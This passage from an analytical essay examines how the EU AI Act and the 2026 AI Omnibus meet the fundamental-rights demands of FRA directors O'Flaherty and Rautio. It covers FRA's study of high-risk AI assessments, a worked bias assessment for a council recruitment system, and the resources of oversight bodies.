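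There is some evidence for the critics. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had more than halved after those same drug rules were introduced, though others dispute how much of the fall the rules caused. Rebecca Janssen and three other economists estimated in 2022 that the GDPR caused about a third of the apps in Google's app store to leave and halved the number of new apps. Some of those apps may have been the kind the GDPR was meant to discourage.

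Regulation can reduce the number of new products, at least for a while, which partly answers O'Flaherty's demand in Dublin for proof. His claim that trustworthy AI will win in the long run is harder to test because he gave no date. He made a better argument in Lisbon, that European states would still have a duty to protect people even if he was wrong about the market.

### His demands and the AI Act of 2024

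Where the adopted Act matches O'Flaherty's demands, he was not necessarily the cause. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 already included risk management, documentation and human oversight, and it mentioned feedback loops more than a year before FRA published its simulations. Pop writes in *Protecting Fundamental Rights in the Age of AI*, a blog post for the European Institute of Public Administration, that the Parliament's draft of June 2023 added an impact assessment, a right to complain and a right to an explanation. That was three months before the Dublin speech. By then, more than 120 civil society groups had raised concerns about the Commission's proposal.

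| Demand | The Act as adopted in 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Broad definition of AI | Covers systems that infer how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, but not software that only follows rules written by people | Partly met |
| Public and private sectors, including small firms | Covers all of them, with simpler paperwork for small firms | Met |
| No loopholes | Exempts defence and national security; lets providers argue that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk | Not met |
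| Attention to all rights | Aims to protect all the rights in the Charter | Met |
| Repeated testing in actual use | Providers must monitor high-risk systems throughout their life; only some deployers must assess the effect on rights, mainly before first use | Partly met |
| Well-staffed, independent oversight | Authorities must act impartially and have expertise in fundamental rights, but governments can choose existing agencies and the Act sets no staff numbers | Partly met |
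| Remedies | Gives people a right to complain and, for some decisions, to an explanation, but not to compensation | Partly met |
| Transparency to the regulator | Gives authorities access to documentation, training data and, if they need it, source code | Met |

O'Flaherty worried about border databases. A database that only stores and retrieves records is probably outside the Act's definition of AI, but the Act does cover AI components of the EU's large border and migration systems. Components in service before August 2027 have until the end of 2030 to comply.

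The adopted Act provides weaker remedies than the Parliament's draft. Pop explains that the draft would have let people go to court if their complaint failed. The Act lets anyone complain to the market surveillance authority but doesn't give them the right to go to court afterwards. In 2025, the Commission also abandoned its proposal for a separate law on compensation.

The Act makes data protection authorities the main supervisors of AI in policing, migration and the courts. They are independent of the government, as O'Flaherty had wanted in 2021, but they are also the "privacy people" he said in Dublin would not be enough on their own. Equality bodies and other Article 77 bodies know more about rights other than privacy, but the Act does not let them fine anyone or take a system out of use.

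## Rautio on applying and simplifying the AI Act

On 23 July 2024, nine days before the AI Act entered into force, Rautio spoke to the EU's justice ministers in Budapest about AI in the courts (*Addressing justice ministers at EU Justice Home Affairs Council meeting*, 2024). By then, the Council of Europe had counted 118 AI systems that European countries were using or developing in the field of justice.

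Rautio accepted that AI could reduce backlogs and help people find out about their rights. But she said rights had to come first where efficiency put them at risk, because the duties in the Charter and the European Convention on Human Rights "do not bend to technological advances".

In court, though, delay can also violate rights, because both texts guarantee a hearing within a reasonable time. A court that takes six years over a custody case isn't obviously putting rights first if it rejects software that would halve the wait. Rautio's three practical conditions are more useful than the general principle, since a ministry can check whether it meets them. People must know when AI plays a part in a decision about them, they must know where and how to complain, and whoever uses the system must be able to explain its use.

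### Simplification and sanctions

By the following spring, EU politicians were talking much more about competitiveness and cutting red tape. In *The Effects of Digital Technologies on Fundamental Rights* (Florence, 15 May 2025), Rautio welcomed simplification, as long as it did not come at the expense of fundamental rights.

She also argued that respect for rights makes technology better. A recruitment tool that is biased against one sex, for example, does not select better candidates. Her argument holds for bias, which is a kind of error, but less so for privacy. A camera system that scans everyone at a station may find more wanted people because it intrudes on more people. In such cases a government has to give something up to protect rights.

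Rautio wanted authorities to enforce the EU's digital laws and not hesitate to impose sanctions. Nobody could yet fine a company under the AI Act, because its penalties only started in August 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a prohibited practice, and €15 million or 3% for breaches of most high-risk duties. But the Act as adopted in 2024 does not include Article 27, which covers the fundamental rights impact assessment, in the list of duties that carry the €15 million fine. Each member state therefore decides whether to punish a deployer that skips the assessment, the safeguard Rautio has promoted most.

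### What providers and deployers did not know

Rautio's next major statement was her foreword to FRA's *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence*, published on 4 December 2025. FRA's researchers held 38 interviews, with 11 providers, ten deployers, five people whose organisations were both, and 12 experts. The interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025 in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. They covered AI systems for asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits.

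None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly checked data protection, technical performance and business or legal risks. More of them knew about discrimination than in FRA's 2020 study, but they did not always act on it. One deployer in recruitment measured bias by sex and age but introduced no new measures.

They rarely thought of the rights most specific to their field. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. A provider of software that recognises asylum seekers' dialects saw no risk to the right to asylum. An expert pointed out that if the software gets the dialect wrong, the authorities will presume the applicant is lying.

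In another case, a deployer of a system that predicts prisoners' behaviour told FRA that audits had found no bias. An expert said the same system appeared to systematically give Roma prisoners higher risk scores. FRA did not test the system, so it is unclear who was right.

Interviewees also disagreed about which systems were high-risk, sometimes when discussing the same system. One thought a system could not be high-risk because it didn't process personal data, though that is not the test in the Act. A provider of software that assesses children's reading thought the software might be exempt because it performed only "a narrow procedural task".

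FRA made seven recommendations, which come down to these:

- Authorities should interpret the definition of AI broadly, so that it includes simple statistical systems.
- They should interpret the exemptions from the high-risk category narrowly, and the Commission should consider deleting any that providers abuse.
- Guidance on impact assessments should cover all rights and give examples for each field.
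- Any simplification should rest on evidence and must not lower existing protection.
- The EU and its member states should pay for more research and bias testing, and for independent oversight.

The study is small, only one of the providers worked in law enforcement, and interviewees may have known about rights they didn't mention. But FRA struggled to find people willing to talk, and those who agreed were probably more confident about their systems than most. If none of them had a structured method, probably few others did.

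The evidence for the recommendation on outside oversight is weaker because FRA's interviewers did not explicitly ask about it. Some interviewees brought it up, but the recommendation relies more on the agency's earlier work.

### An impact assessment for a recruitment system

Rautio returned to these findings in Venice on 20 April 2026, in *Privacy Symposium Conference 2026*. She said that compliance with fundamental rights "is not optional - it is a legal obligation". This is true for a ministry applying EU law. The Charter mostly doesn't bind private companies directly, so their obligations come mainly from the AI Act, the GDPR and equality law.

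One of Rautio's examples was a recruitment system biased toward men. If the employer were a city council, Article 27 would require it to carry out an impact assessment, which most private employers do not have to do. FRA's 2025 study sets out four steps.

First, the council describes the system and its purpose. The software ranks applications for 50 office jobs and passes the top 100 to a recruiter. Its developer trained it on past hiring decisions, which favoured men.

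Next, the council identifies who could be affected. Obvious groups include women, older people, people with disabilities and people from ethnic minorities.

The third step is to assess the harm to their rights and find ways to prevent it. FRA wants every assessment to cover data protection, equality and access to a remedy, and then any other relevant rights, such as the right to work. To check equality, the council tries the software on 1,000 old applications, half of them from women, who are as well qualified as the men. These invented figures show what it might find:

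| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Shortlisted by the software | 70 | 30 |
| Hired by a fair recruiter | 35 | 15 |

The recruiter treats everyone on the shortlist equally and hires half of them, but only 15 of the 50 jobs go to women. The recruiter can't correct the bias because about 20 women who should have been on the shortlist are among the 900 people the software rejected. Somebody could read those 900 applications too, but then the software would save little time. A real recruiter may also trust the ranking too much, which researchers call automation bias.

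This is why Rautio said in Venice that human review may not be enough when the system is flawed. FRA found that providers and deployers nevertheless relied heavily on human review.

The council could also use a test described by an expert in FRA's study, who removes the obvious clues to each applicant's sex from recruitment data and then tries to predict it from what is left. If the prediction works, the recruitment software can probably infer sex from the remaining data too. The expert warned that correcting one bias can make another worse, for example against women from a migrant background. The council would therefore have to compare the results for several groups and keep checking samples of rejected applications after it starts using the system.

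Ethnic bias is harder to test for because CVs rarely mention ethnicity. One provider used nationality instead and admitted it was not a very good substitute.

The council also has to tell applicants that software ranks them and how they can challenge the result. Finally, it decides whether it needs the system, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk when recruiters could read the applications themselves. If the software still shortlists men more than twice as often as equally qualified women, the council should not use it.

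Article 27 mainly requires the deployer to say what it will do if the harm occurs. FRA sensibly argues that preventing the harm is an essential part of the assessment too, but a reluctant deployer could read the text more narrowly. The council is also judging its own system, and Rautio said in Venice that such self-assessments only work properly alongside independent oversight by bodies with enough money and expertise.

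### New powers for Article 77 bodies, but few new resources

Some of that oversight should come from Article 77 bodies, which can obtain documents about high-risk AI systems. Rautio was concerned that many of them have to do this without extra staff or money, and that too many bodies share the responsibility.

A woman rejected by the council's software might have to deal with several authorities. The equality body knows about sex discrimination, the data protection authority knows about the use of personal data, and an ombudsman may handle complaints against the council. The market surveillance authority can order changes to the system, but may know less about discrimination than the equality body.

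Member states had to name their Article 77 bodies by 2 November 2024. Paolucci writes in *Fundamental Rights Authorities and the AI Act* that many met the deadline or published at least part of their lists, but Italy did not. Ireland named nine bodies, including its human rights commission and its Environmental Protection Agency. According to Digital Austria's *Article 77 AI Act*, Austria's bodies work in fields ranging from child protection and equal treatment to media supervision and elections. Long lists like these cover most rights, but they make it harder to know which body should act first.

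The evidence on resources is better for data protection authorities than for equality bodies. In 2024 FRA reported that some data protection authorities were struggling to carry out their duties, partly because EU laws kept adding new ones. FRA's *Stronger awareness and resources needed for effective data protection in law enforcement* (October 2026) again called for more resources for these authorities, which are the main supervisors of high-risk AI systems in policing. Since June 2026, two EU directives have required governments to give equality bodies the resources they need, but this doesn't guarantee that governments will do so.

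Rautio invited Article 77 bodies to Vienna in autumn 2026. According to FRA (2026), they were to discuss the challenges of oversight and share good practice. It is unclear whether the meeting has taken place or produced anything. Even a successful meeting could not have given these bodies more staff, because only their governments can do that.

### FRA's own work on the rules

Rautio also said in Venice that FRA was helping to write the practical rules for the AI Act. It was supporting the AI Office with the template for impact assessments and had recently joined the European committee that develops the Act's technical standards.

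The standards could matter more than Rautio's speeches, because a provider's system is legally presumed to comply with the Act if the provider follows them. If the standards cover data protection in detail but other rights only briefly, many providers will probably do the same.

FRA's seat on the AI Act's Advisory Forum probably gives it less influence. FRA is one of five permanent members, alongside 174 others from business, academia and civil society (FRA, 2026). The forum was due to hold its first meeting on 19 June 2026, almost two years after Rautio told ministers in Budapest about the seat. By then the Parliament had voted on the amendments to the Act.

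### What the AI Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed those amendments on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package on digital law, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The Parliament and the Council changed several of them:

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Law as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | Duties start six months after the Commission confirms that standards and other support are ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | Duties start on 2 December 2027 |
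| High-risk AI in regulated products | The same, but after 12 months, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | Duties start on 2 August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Governments and the Commission encourage training, but companies have no duty | Providers and deployers must still take measures to support it |
| Systems that providers exempt from the high-risk category | No registration in the EU database | Registration remains |
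| Sensitive data, such as ethnicity, for detecting bias | Permitted in more cases | Permitted in more cases |
| Article 77 bodies' access to documents | Through the market surveillance authority | Through the market surveillance authority |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Parliament and the Council rejected the Commission's flexible start date in favour of fixed dates. Their negotiators reached a deal in May 2026. The Parliament approved it on 16 June and, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, the Council did so on 29 June. The AI Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties were due to start.

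It did not stop enforcement of the rest of the AI Act. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), market surveillance authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 as planned, although some member states had not yet set up those authorities.

### The case for and against the delay

PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that the official reason for the delay was to put the necessary standards and support in place first. Without them, a company can't be sure what a regulator will accept. The Commission had also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk.

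FRA's interviews partly support this argument. Several interviewees wanted a template or questionnaire, and one working on public benefits complained of "somewhat drowning" in well-meaning guidelines and regulations. If a deployer has to assess rights before anyone has explained how, it may well produce a document that doesn't protect anyone.

People have to wait 16 months longer for the AI Act's protections. The GDPR and equality law still apply in the meantime, but neither requires a provider to have the full risk management system set out in the Act.

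Delaying the high-risk duties can also permanently exempt more products, because the duties generally don't apply to private-sector systems already on the market when they start. Under the old timetable, a recruitment tool sold to private employers had to be on the market before August 2026 to be exempt. The cutoff is now December 2027. A company could launch a biased tool in November 2027, leave its design alone and never have to meet the high-risk requirements. The lack of standards justifies giving companies more time, but not exempting their products indefinitely.

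The change to Article 77 is more balanced. An equality body gets help with an uncooperative provider, but it also depends on another authority, which may be slow or have different priorities.

### Rautio's position on the AI Omnibus

Rautio stood somewhere between the two sides. In her December 2025 foreword to an FRA study, she wrote that changes to the Act "should not jeopardise fundamental rights protection". She called for timely implementation and wanted governments and companies to start preparing whether or not it was delayed. In the same study, FRA suggested that practical guidance might be a better way to simplify the law than changing it.

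Rautio did not say which of the Commission's amendments would jeopardise rights. FRA said in its press release that the study's findings did not directly address the proposal, because the agency had finished writing the study before the Commission published the proposal. In Venice, with the negotiations nearly over, Rautio said only that she was curious to learn more about the Parliament's work on the proposal.

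The EU's data protection authorities were much more specific. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the aim of making the Act easier to apply, as Rautio did. But they opposed ending registration for exempted systems because they thought this would encourage providers to exempt themselves without good reason. They also wanted tighter limits on the use of sensitive data and asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original dates for some duties.

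The difference is partly institutional. The Commission has to consult the data protection authorities on proposals that affect personal data, but FRA can publish an opinion on a bill only if it is asked to. A director can still say more in a speech, and Rautio had a good reason to. FRA had just recommended that the Commission use the register to monitor how providers apply the exemptions, and the Commission was proposing to remove exempted systems from the register. She didn't mention this in her foreword or her Venice speech.

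Rautio's Venice speech appears to have been her last devoted to AI. When she addressed the justice ministers again, in Luxembourg on 2 October 2026, her subject was *Combating racism and related forms of hatred and discrimination in the EU* (2026). The AI Omnibus was law by then. Rautio had said that simplification must not reduce the protection of fundamental rights, but the permanent exemption for systems launched during the delay seems to do that.
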